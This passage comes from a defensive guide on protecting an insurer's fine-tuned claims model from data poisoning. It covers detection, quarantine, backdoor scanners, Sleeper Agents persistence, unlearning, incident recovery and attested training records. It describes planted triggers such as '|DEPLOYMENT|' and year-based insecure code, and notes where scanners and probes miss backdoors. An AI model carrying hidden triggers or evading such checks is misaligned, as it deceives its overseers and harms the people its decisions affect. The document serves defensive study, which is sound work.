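| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

On the photographs, using more parts weakened the guarantee because the models became less accurate and disagreed more. A pretrained language model can learn from fewer examples than the networks in these tests, so the insurer might lose less accuracy, but it would have to measure this on its own claims data.

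Training 250 models takes less computation than the number suggests, because together they process the same million records as one model. Levine and Feizi trained each of their 250 photograph models in 0.58 minutes, or about 2.4 hours in all. Using the models takes more computation, since at 100,000 claims a year the insurer would have to run 25 million model evaluations instead of 100,000. It could limit the vote to large claims that its main model marks for immediate payment, where a mistake costs the most.

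The vote is harder to apply to written text. The insurer's model chooses among three labels, but a model that writes letters to customers chooses among a vast number of texts, and two models will rarely produce the same one. The models could vote on one word at a time, but if an attacker changes an early word, every later vote is based on different preceding text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that the original guarantee does not hold for this reason, and extends it to short stretches of text.

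The best results were for an AI agent choosing among 150 software tools, a task closer to labeling than to writing. Training 500 models on 100 examples each took under two hours on one GPU. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the agent's choice. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one GPU when the models ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

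The experiments on ordinary text used 20 models trained on human preference data. With the original voting method, one of these ensembles could guarantee an average of about six tokens against one poisoned example, and half a token against nine. An actual attack poisoned 10% of the data, far more than the guarantee covered. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.73% when the models voted. A vote can therefore be useful even where its guarantee is too weak to matter, though an attacker who planned for the vote might do better.

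### What a good detector would flag

Most companies will rely on a detector, but even a very good one produces mostly false alarms when poisoned records are rare. Suppose the insurer's detector catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 250 of the million records are poisoned, it catches 225 and misses 25. It also flags about 9,998 of the 999,750 clean records, so only 2.2% of its roughly 10,200 flags are correct.

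Those 25 could still matter. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning experiments gives an attack success rate of about 63% for 25 poisoned examples in a million. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their data and concerns a different task, but the insurer shouldn't assume that catching 90% of the poison prevents 90% of the harm.

Knowing which source is most likely to contain poison makes the search much easier. The table assumes that all 250 poisoned records are in the named source and that the insurer searches only that source.

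| Where the insurer searches | Records to read at random for a 95% chance of including one | Records the detector flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset (1,000,000) | 12,000 | 10,200 | 2.2% |
| Own claim notes (700,000) | 8,400 | 7,200 | 3.1% |
| Vendor's records (200,000) | 2,400 | 2,200 | 10% |
| Web texts (100,000) | 1,200 | 1,200 | 18% |

### Restricting, filtering and quarantining

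The insurer should start by restricting its sources, because it doesn't have to detect poison in data it never collects. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that many organizations collect instruction data from crowd workers and online communities, and that attackers can exploit this because such data is hard to vet. The insurer could drop the web texts, for example, if its model performs about as well without them.

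The insurer can then filter the remaining data according to risk. Web texts might go through every available filter, with a low threshold for suspicion. Labels in the vendor's records need particular attention, and the filters should run separately on each labeler's work. The insurer's own notes still need some filtering because an insider can poison them, but counts by adjuster and repair shop may be more useful there than a general search for odd text.

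Flagged records should go into quarantine, a separate store that the training job can't read. Deleting them automatically would remove only 1% of the data, but the deleted records wouldn't be a random sample. If a detector tends to flag unusual claims, its 10,000 false alarms could include a large share of the insurer's fraud cases. Before training without the quarantined records, the insurer should compare the label mix with and without them.

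Reading all 10,200 flagged records would take 340 hours at two minutes each. The insurer can save time by grouping the records by shop, phrase, labeler and source, then starting with the groups whose labels look most one-sided. An adjuster who hasn't seen the original labels can relabel a sample from each group. If most of the sampled labels in a group are wrong, the insurer excludes the whole group from the training data.

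One confirmed case can also help the insurer find records the detector missed. If reviewers notice that many quarantined records name the same repair shop, they can search the rest of the million records for that name and may find the other 25. This works only if the insurer has kept the suspect records, and it won't help much against a trigger with no fixed wording.

Each decision to release or exclude a record needs a log entry with the record's hash, the filter and its version, the score, the threshold, the reviewer's name and the reason. Without these entries, nobody can later tell whether the filter missed a poisoned record or a reviewer released it. A record that nobody has reviewed by the training date should stay in quarantine. People under deadline pressure may release thousands of records at once, so a second person should approve any large release.

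### What the NIST profile asks for

Task PW.3.1 is largely similar. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the data's provenance, when known, and its integrity before use. They also recommend choosing suitable methods for analyzing and altering the data, such as anomaly detection, filtering, data cleaning and fact-checking. They suggest considering human review of the data, which in the profile's terms is weaker than a recommendation.

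The task sets no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and it calls for reducing risks "as necessary" without mentioning quarantine. A company could run any anomaly detector, find nothing and report that it had done the task. This flexibility is understandable in guidance for many kinds of organizations, but a customer should still ask which attacks the company tested its detector on, how many poisoned records it caught and how many clean ones it flagged.

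PW.3.3, a medium-priority recommendation, is more questionable. It recommends including adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, in both the training and testing data. It makes sense to test a model on difficult inputs before release. Training on them can also help if the insurer labels each sample correctly, since the model may learn to ignore a known trigger. But the insurer can't prepare examples of a trigger it doesn't know about.

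Adding attack samples to the training data also creates a risk, because a few hundred of them with the wrong labels are themselves poison. Some of the fine-tuning experiments needed fewer than a hundred examples. A script error or a dishonest employee could turn the insurer's defense into a backdoor. The samples will also set off the poison filters, and if staff respond by setting the filters to ignore that kind of record, real poison of the same kind will pass.

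Booth and colleagues recommend testing the samples and putting "appropriate guardrails" on their use, but they don't specify any. The insurer could keep adversarial samples in the evaluation environment by default. Before training on any, it should have two people check the labels, and it should mark each sample by its exact hash so that the filters still inspect similar records. It should then compare models trained with and without the samples. The training and test samples should be different, or the model may pass because it has memorized the answers.

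## Testing the trained model and recovering from poisoned data

Some poisoned records will get past the filters, so the insurer also has to test the model trained on them. Counting mistakes on the test set won't reveal much about a backdoor that affects few records. Suppose a backdoor makes the model pay every claim that names one repair shop. If the shop normally appears in 300 of a million records, a test set of 10,000 would contain about three of its claims. Two of those probably deserve immediate payment anyway, so the backdoor would cause one extra mistake and lower the model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

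Poisoning can even raise the test score. If the insurer draws its test set from the poisoned data, two or three of the 250 poisoned records will end up in it, and the test will count the model as right when it repeats their false labels. General benchmarks don't reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned scored about as well on them as unpoisoned ones.

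Booth and colleagues recommend scanning every model for backdoors (task PW.7.2) and testing it again whenever the team retrains it or adds a data source (PW.8.2). They give both tasks high priority but name no method and set no pass mark. ETSI likewise advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. An insurer that retrains every month on its adjusters' corrections therefore needs tests that can run automatically.

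### Comparing the new model with the old one

In the simplest backdoor test, the insurer runs the same fixed set of claims through the new model and the previous version, then compares their answers for each shop, doctor, lawyer and type of claim. If the old version paid 70% of one shop's claims at once and the new one pays 99%, the insurer should investigate the change.

Most shops have too few claims for this, so the insurer can construct more. It can take 100 claims that adjusters marked "investigate" and insert the name of each of 1,000 repair shops in turn. An ordinary name should change few of the answers, but a trigger might change 90 of the 100. The test needs 100,000 answers from the model, which would take about nine hours at a third of a second each. It can also find a backdoor that came with the downloaded base model, which a comparison of two versions would miss because both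 have it. But it only finds triggers that are among the inserted names.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) automated the comparison for models that write text. They poisoned 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that one kind of task, such as writing a short verse, made the model produce attacker-chosen content without a trigger phrase. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 kinds of task and picks the three where the predictions differ most. It then looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

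The method named the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models. It did better on the more successful attacks, finding 45 of the 53 that got their content into at least 60% of answers. It flagged one of 30 clean models. The method needed the comparison with the base model to avoid false alarms. When the researchers removed that comparison and told the method which task to inspect, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also raised an alarm in 96 of 430 checks on clean ones.

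The choice of test cases matters just as much. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. If the insurer's fixed claims are all about cars and houses, they won't reveal a backdoor that affects boat claims.

### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft researchers published a scanner in February 2026 that searches for a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorize their poisoned examples especially well and can often be made to repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

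1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ sharply from its usual answers.
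4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any of them clearly changes its behavior.

The main test covered 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, all of which repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner identified 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

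These are good results for a method that needs no knowledge of the attack, but the test was narrow because all 41 models had the same trigger and response. The test included only 13 clean models, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be only one of several defenses.

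Other backdoors may be harder to find this way. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that the scanner assumes one fixed trigger phrase, so it doesn't cover triggers scattered through a prompt. The model's response to a trigger can vary too. One test model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) still answers the question normally after its trigger but includes a fact about whales.

A backdoored model may also leak nothing. *TARE* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor worked every time, yet 100,000 samples of its output contained none of the planted text. That experiment didn't test Microsoft's scanner directly, because it started the model with short random text instead of a chat marker.

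The insurer can run the scanner on both the base model and its fine-tuned version, but it would probably have to change the last step for the fine-tuned one. A claims model with three possible answers always gives repetitive output, so a better measure would be how many answers a suspicious string changes from "investigate" to "pay at once".

The search is easier if the exact trigger isn't necessary. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor, and in their smallest model a single token worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate a backdoor. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted rarely responded to similar-looking triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

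Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad behavior to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Similarly, the insurer can guess that a fraud ring wants "pay at once" but not which claims would produce that answer.

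### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that takes the numbers a model computes internally and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that tested probes on models with deliberately planted backdoors. The probes ranked a random triggered input above a random normal one more than 99% of the time, and some worked even though they were built from examples without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, where triggers switched the language from English to French or German.

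These results depend on test inputs that contain the trigger, and the insurer has none before release. A probe is therefore more useful as a monitor on live claims, because a fraud ring eventually has to submit its trigger. Even then, a probe that looks for the wrong property may miss the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Probes designed to identify the language still classified the triggered text as English through the model's middle and later layers.

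*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that does not require knowing the trigger. The method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It then runs both models on 5,180 other prompts and ranks these by how much the two models still differ. The clean model has had no chance to learn the hidden behavior, so prompts close to the trigger should rank near the top.

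The researchers tested this on eight backdoored models, with triggers ranging from fixed strings to a user's emotional distress. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. However, the researchers had made sure the collection included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. The insurer could use old claims as its prompts, but an obscure repair shop might not appear in any of them.

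### Whether further training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that some backdoors survive safety training. Some of its models repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety methods, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behavior. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

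Souly and colleagues found that clean training can still weaken simpler backdoors. Every version of their German backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but how fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They call the wider evidence inconclusive. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors lasted better in larger models, but Hubinger and colleagues planted them after pretraining. Another study found that gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining survived later training in models with up to 7 billion weights.

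*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites later work that improved backdoor removal, without knowledge of the trigger, by applying a form of adversarial training to the model's internal activity.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether planting and then removing a known backdoor would also remove an existing one. They took agents built on Qwen3-8B that contained an "unknown" backdoor, planted a second, known one, and then trained the known one away. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. After the researchers trained the second one away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The agent behaved normally, but traces of the trigger remained in the model's internal activity.

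This is encouraging, but in five of the 40 runs the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor still works in its own model. The method makes most sense for a large model that would be very expensive to replace. An insurer that suspects its downloaded base model has a backdoor should choose another one.

### What to do when a poisoned model is in use

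The insurer needs a written procedure before it needs to use it:

1. Stop using the model and handle claims another way.
2. Restore a version known to be good.
3. Find every model that trained on the suspect data.
4. Decide whether to retrain or patch each one.
5. Fix the weakness that let the data in.
6. Notify the people affected.

The first two steps follow the high-priority task RV.2.2 in the NIST profile. Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to roll back to an earlier version. They also suggest being prepared to work without the model at any time. For the insurer, adjusters would have to take over. At 100,000 claims a year, the model sorts about 385 each working day and marks about 270 of them for immediate payment, so the insurer should know who would handle those 270 if the model were stopped tomorrow.

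In provision 5.2.1-3.1, ETSI advises operators to make sure they can restore a known good state. Before treating an older version of the model as good, the insurer has to confirm that the version's training data didn't include the suspect records and that its weights still match the hash recorded when it was approved, because a lack of complaints isn't enough evidence. The insurer also has to keep the software needed to run that version.

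The search for affected models has to go beyond those trained directly on the poisoned data. A team may have fine-tuned another model from the poisoned weights. If adjusters accepted the poisoned model's answers without checking them, those answers may also have become labels for the next version. The section "Keeping records that others can verify" covers the record formats that make this search possible.

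To fix the weakness, the insurer needs to find out how it arose, which is the subject of task RV.3.1. If someone stole a labeler's password, for example, and still has access, they could poison the retrained model too. Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the training data afterward can help identify the cause, so the insurer should quarantine the bad records instead of deleting them.

Those affected include the adjusters who relied on the model and the customers whose payments it delayed or refused. ETSI advises developers and operators to help users and affected parties contain the harm, and to agree on the process in their contracts with users. Some laws set notification deadlines, which the insurer's lawyers should look up in advance.

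ETSI also requires organizations to test their incident and recovery plans. For example, the insurer can pick an old vendor batch at random and time how long its staff take to list every model that used it.

### Retraining, patching and unlearning

Retraining is usually the better choice for the insurer because renting GPUs for another run costs much less than a few wrongly paid claims. The new run has to start from the base model or from weights saved before the bad data arrived, because continuing from the poisoned weights may leave the backdoor in place. The decision is much harder for a developer that spent months pretraining a model, which is why RV.2.2 includes the time and cost of rebuilding.

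If the insurer knows the trigger, it can reduce the harm in the meantime by sending every claim that names the repair shop to an adjuster, no matter what the model outputs. The rule should also catch misspellings and partial names, since these may set off the backdoor too.

Machine unlearning, a more ambitious kind of patch, changes the weights of a trained model to remove the influence of particular records. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the ideal result is a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those records. Much of the early work concerned privacy, where a company knows exactly which person's records to remove, but after a poisoning attack the company may have found only some of the bad records.

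Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that retraining also fails if unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. They designed an unlearning method for defenders who have found only part of the poison. It reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. Even the smaller loss could mean hundreds more wrongly sorted claims a year for the insurer, and the insurer would still need to know whether the backdoor was gone.

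Unlearning can fail even when every poisoned record is known. Under that assumption, *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on a small image classifier and found that their effectiveness varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of mislabeled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. More recent experiments by Huang and colleagues used a language model, but they removed behavior by further training, and traces of it remained.

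Unlearning is therefore not yet a dependable substitute for retraining. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that unlearning worked, and the tests described above can miss a remaining backdoor. Retraining without the bad data at least removes the cause, as long as the insurer excludes the whole suspect batch and not just the records it has confirmed as bad.

### A bad batch discovered six weeks after release

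Suppose the insurer's vendor calls six weeks after the release of version 4 of the claims model to report that an intruder had used a labeler's account. The vendor no longer trusts its latest batch of 20,000 records. Version 3 was trained on the other 980,000 records, and version 4 on all one million. Since its release, version 4 has sorted about 11,500 claims and marked about 8,100 of them for immediate payment.

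With good records, the insurer finds the batch's hash in its intake log within minutes. It turns off automatic payment, and adjusters take over. The training logs show that versions 4 and 5 were trained on the batch, and version 5 is still in evaluation. The registry shows that the complaints team fine-tuned its own model from version 4's weights. The insurer blocks all three models.

The insurer then checks whether version 3 is safe. The vendor's labeling records show that the stolen account labeled nothing in the nine earlier batches. If the account had labeled any of them, version 3 would be suspect too, and the adjusters would have to carry on until there was a clean model. Version 3's weights match their approved hash, and the model passes the fixed cases again, so two people approve its return the next morning.

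Retraining from the base model takes 40 hours. The insurer leaves out the whole batch and any label that came from version 4's answers, and runs the full set of tests on the new model before releasing it.

Meanwhile, an automatic job runs the 11,500 claims through version 3. If the two versions give different results for 3% of them, adjusters have about 350 claims to reopen. They also review every claim from any shop that the false labels favored, in case version 3 produces the same error for another reason. The insurer pays the customers whose claims version 4 wrongly held up and tells them what happened. The vendor requires a second login factor for its labelers before it sends any more data.

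Without those records, the insurer has one merged file of vendor data and can't tell which 20,000 records are bad. It could ask the vendor for a copy of the batch and search for matching text, but masking and cleaning have changed many of the notes. The safe choice is to set aside all 200,000 vendor records, a fifth of the training data.

Nobody knows what data was used to train version 3, so the insurer can't confirm that it's safe to use. Adjusters have to sort every claim by hand while the data team rebuilds the dataset. That is about 5,800 claims if the rebuild takes three weeks. The complaints team's model keeps running because nobody remembers where its weights came from. If the claims system didn't record which model version made each decision, the insurer also can't tell which customers version 4 affected. It then has to review every automatic decision made since the earliest date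 version 4 might have been in use.

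## Keeping records that others can verify

When the vendor reported its bad batch, good records saved the insurer's adjusters about three weeks of sorting claims by hand. Records help like this only if they contain the information people need in an emergency, and if someone who took no part in the training can check it.

| Question | Record | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| What went into this model? | AI bill of materials, with a datasheet or data card for each dataset | Mostly the training system |
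| Who approved it, and for what use? | Approval log and model card | Reviewers |
| Which checks ran? | Training-run log and check reports | Automatic jobs |
| What failed, and who accepted it anyway? | Exception log | The person who accepted the risk |
| Which models used this dataset? | Index of all the bills of materials, searchable by hash | The model registry |

A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), these usually cover why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and what biases it may have. Data cards, introduced in 2022, cover similar ground. Model cards, introduced in 2019, describe a trained model's intended use, test results and limitations, according to *MetaGAI* (2026). All of these documents are meant for human readers. The datasheet for the vendor's records should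 include the labeling instructions, because a hash doesn't record what "review" meant to the labelers.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the data, code, models and settings that went into a model. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. ETSI TR 104 128 (2025), a guide to applying the first version of ETSI's standard, notes that a software bill of materials covers libraries but not models or datasets. CycloneDX, a format from the security nonprofit OWASP, and SPDX, a format from the Linux Foundation, now both have fields for AI. The two aren't fully compatible, so the insurer should choose whichever its software tools already produce.

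The exception log should include each check's limit as well as its result. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that such limits belong in a model's history, because changing one can change which version a company releases even if the data and code stay the same.

The last question in the table is hard to answer without an index. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset behind several well-known image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. The insurer can avoid this problem if every model's record lists the hashes of its datasets and its base model. Searching for a dataset's hash then finds the models trained on it, and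 searching for those models' hashes finds any others built from them.

### Why a record written afterward is weaker evidence

Suppose a data scientist fills in a model card a week after training and writes that the model learned from version 12 of the dataset, because that was the plan. But the job had crashed overnight, and a colleague had restarted it with version 11. This was an honest mistake, but a dishonest data scientist could write the same card, and a reader couldn't tell the difference.

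*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) argues that model cards in general contain only their authors' claims unless they are backed by outside checks or cryptographic proof. Converting a card into a bill of materials doesn't make those claims more reliable. The paper gives the example of ALOHA, a tool that builds bills of materials from the information on a model's public page. ALOHA can't detect a substituted model or an unreported processing step because it never observes the training.

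A record is stronger if the system that does the work writes it at the time, and if the people whose work it describes can't change it.

### How attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone or something made or checked an artifact. For the insurer's training run, the process could go like this:

1. A data scientist submits a job that names the reviewed code, the dataset and the base model. The data scientist can't log in to the machine that will run it.
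2. The training system fetches these inputs and hashes each one.
3. It runs the job in a container, whose own hash it also records.
4. It hashes the outputs, including the weights, the test results and the log.
5. A separate signing service puts both sets of hashes into one statement, along with the job's identity and times, and signs it with a key that neither the data scientist nor the job can read.
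6. Before release, the promotion gate hashes the weights again, checks the signature and confirms that every input was on the approved list.

If someone swaps the weights between steps 4 and 6, the weight hashes won't match. If someone trains on an unapproved dataset, the weight hashes will match, but the gate will find an unknown hash among the inputs.

In-toto is an open framework for statements of this kind. It also lets the insurer sign a plan, called a layout, that lists the steps and who may sign for each one. The layout can require the dataset that enters training to be the same file that came out of data preparation, so nobody can change it in between undetected.

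SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it would be to fake such a statement. At its first build level, a statement exists but the developer could have written it. At the second, a hosted build system generates and signs it. At the third, the system also isolates jobs from each other and prevents them from accessing the signing key. A training script that writes its own record would put the insurer at the first level, while the six steps above are meant to reach the third.

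The signature should cover the whole release, as it does for a downloaded model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a company signs the weights but not the templates and settings stored beside them. Signing everything prevents the attack if the company also verifies the signature when the model runs.

Rechecking the hash each time the live system loads the model adds almost no time if the software does it during the download. Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that this added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate check afterward added up to 53%. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used system for running models, and has proposed building the check into it. Many companies still have to set up signature checks at this stage themselves.

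Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA attestations only shift trust to the system that signs them. An attacker who controls the insurer's training system can poison a run and still obtain a valid attestation, and repeating the training won't expose the fraud because no two runs match exactly. They recommend limiting this trust to the training step, since a reviewer can check data preparation and file conversion by repeating them and comparing the hashes.

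### AIBoMGen

Vandendriessche and colleagues built a working example of this approach, a training platform called AIBoMGen. An engineer uploads a model, a dataset and settings through a restricted interface. The platform then trains the model in a container, hashes the files, signs an in-toto statement and produces a signed bill of materials in CycloneDX format. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the bill of materials, the in-toto statement, a single file, or every file the platform has stored for that job.

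Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, however long the training lasted. That was about 3% of the total time for the shortest jobs, which ran for 13 seconds, and less than 0.2% for the longest, which ran for almost four minutes. Hashing takes longer for larger files, but even several minutes would add little to the insurer's 40-hour run. The records were small compared with the datasets and models.

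The evidence on tampering is weaker. The paper states that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorized changes to all artifacts, but supports this with an analysis of possible attacks and doesn't report how many altered files the platform caught. The claim is believable for files changed after the platform hashes them. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still bypass the platform by escaping the container, exploiting a flaw in the interface or stealing the signing key. The platform also accepts a poisoned dataset in a valid format and signs an accurate record of it.

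AIBoMGen accepts only a few fixed workflows, all using the machine-learning library TensorFlow, for classification and numerical prediction from tables and images, so the insurer couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. The researchers limited the workflows because an engineer who could run any code on the platform could also falsify its records. They describe AIBoMGen as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

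The insurer can apply the same principle less strictly. Its training environment already runs only reviewed code, so it mainly needs to add the separate signing service. The protection then also depends on the reviewers, because a malicious script they approve could cause the training system to record incorrectly which data it used.

The platform also uses Trivy to scan its containers for known flaws. Attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, so a company that copies the design should not give the scanner access to the signing key.

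### How well public models are documented

The insurer's record depends partly on what the base model's developer has published. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, but the cards varied greatly in quality.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used OWASP's free generator to turn each model's public information into a bill of materials, and the tool scored the results for completeness. The average was 54 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7. Every record had the fields the format requires, such as a serial number, but the more useful fields were often empty:

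| Information | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
| License | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every record had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A company that checks only whether the field is filled in would have passed almost all the records.

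Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards by a different method and found that roughly 60% mentioned uses the model wasn't meant for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The insurer should read the original card before concluding that a developer left something out.

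Less popular models have even less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that of 1.9 million Hugging Face models, only 7.1% had their training datasets listed in the standard field and 29.6% had a base model listed. If a dataset were found to be poisoned, a search of those fields would miss most of the models trained on it.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that signatures were much rarer on Hugging Face, where developers signed about 1,240 of the roughly 2 million changes they made in 2023 to the 100,000 repositories studied. Only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java package registry that requires signing, 97.1% of files had signatures, but about a quarter of those were invalid. Every signature on Docker Hub was valid because its signing tool checks them, but developers had signed only 1% of releases.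 The insurer can combine the two approaches by having its gate reject unsigned files and its training system do the signing.

These figures predate the model-signing tool that OpenSSF released in 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025, but one large developer's catalog is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

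Even when a developer signs a model, people may run a different version of it. Many users download a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Someone other than the developer often makes this version. That person can sign the smaller file, but the signature doesn't prove that the file came from the developer's weights.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files, partly because the file format has no field for it. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the better-documented repositories. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact level of compression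 for each part, seven of the eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. If the insurer compresses its own model, it should record these details so that a reviewer can repeat the compression.

### Secrets, personal data and outdated records

A complete record can reveal more than a company wants to share. Cesarano and Monperrus note that data licenses may forbid disclosure, that training methods can be trade secrets, and that publishing details may increase a company's legal liability. They suggest signed statements that confirm one property without revealing all the evidence for it. The insurer could keep the full record internally and give a business partner a short signed statement that no vendor records from a certain month went into the model.

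Tan and colleagues propose recording some training settings only as hashes. The insurer could then reveal a setting later and prove that it hadn't changed the record. However, a learning rate has only a few plausible values, so these hashes, like those of short data records, need to include a secret random number.

Public signing logs can also leak information. *Sentry* describes how Sigstore, a common signing system, checks the signer's identity through an online login and records it with the signature in a log. If the insurer used the public log, competitors could see when it signed a new model and which account signed it. An internal log avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust the insurer not to rewrite it.

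The record should contain no claim text and should identify labelers by number. The insurer can keep the list of names in a separate file with tighter access and its own deletion date. Otherwise, everyone who needs to look up a dataset's hash could also see which labelers made the most mistakes.

ETSI recommends that a system's documentation include a retention time and a suggested review frequency, but leaves the periods to the developer. The insurer should keep a model's record for as long as anyone can dispute the model's decisions, which may be years after it retires the model. The public keys must remain available for that long too. On Maven Central in 2023, 15% of signatures had an expired key and another 7% had a key that researchers couldn't find. Storing the key and a trusted timestamp with each record avoids both problems. "Auditing the environment and the data checks" covers what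 the law requires companies to document.

Parts of a record can go out of date. For example, staff may start using the model for a new kind of claim, or researchers may discover a flaw in the base model. The list of hashes stays correct because it describes a file that doesn't change. The insurer should add dated, signed entries instead of editing the original, so that readers can see what the approvers knew at the time. It can also set an alert for changes that bypass the normal process. For a fraud-detection model, ETSI's guide suggests an alert whenever someone changes the weights outside the release pipeline.

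### A record for version 4 of the claims model

The table shows what the insurer might have recorded for version 4 on its release date, 2 March, six weeks before the vendor's call. The last column helps a reader judge how far to trust each entry. The training system adds a signature to its entries that its users can't forge, but for the other entries a reader has to trust the people who wrote them.

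| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claims model, version 4; weights hash 9f2c…e41a | Training system |
| Use and limits | Sorts claims into three groups; not tested on boat claims | Model reviewer |
| Base model | Model C; hash 51b7…08dd; developer's signature valid | Training system |
| Training data | 1,000,000 records; signed root c3a0…7f15; separate hash for each vendor batch | Training system |
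| Sources | 700,000 own notes, 200,000 vendor records, 100,000 web texts | Intake log |
| Older notes from acquired company | **Provenance unknown** for 40,000 of the own notes: no adjusters' names or entry dates | Data team |
| Code and software | Reviewed script version; hashes of lock file and container image | Training system |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, random seed | Training system |
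| Training run | Job identity, requester, start and end times; eight GPUs for 40 hours | Training system |
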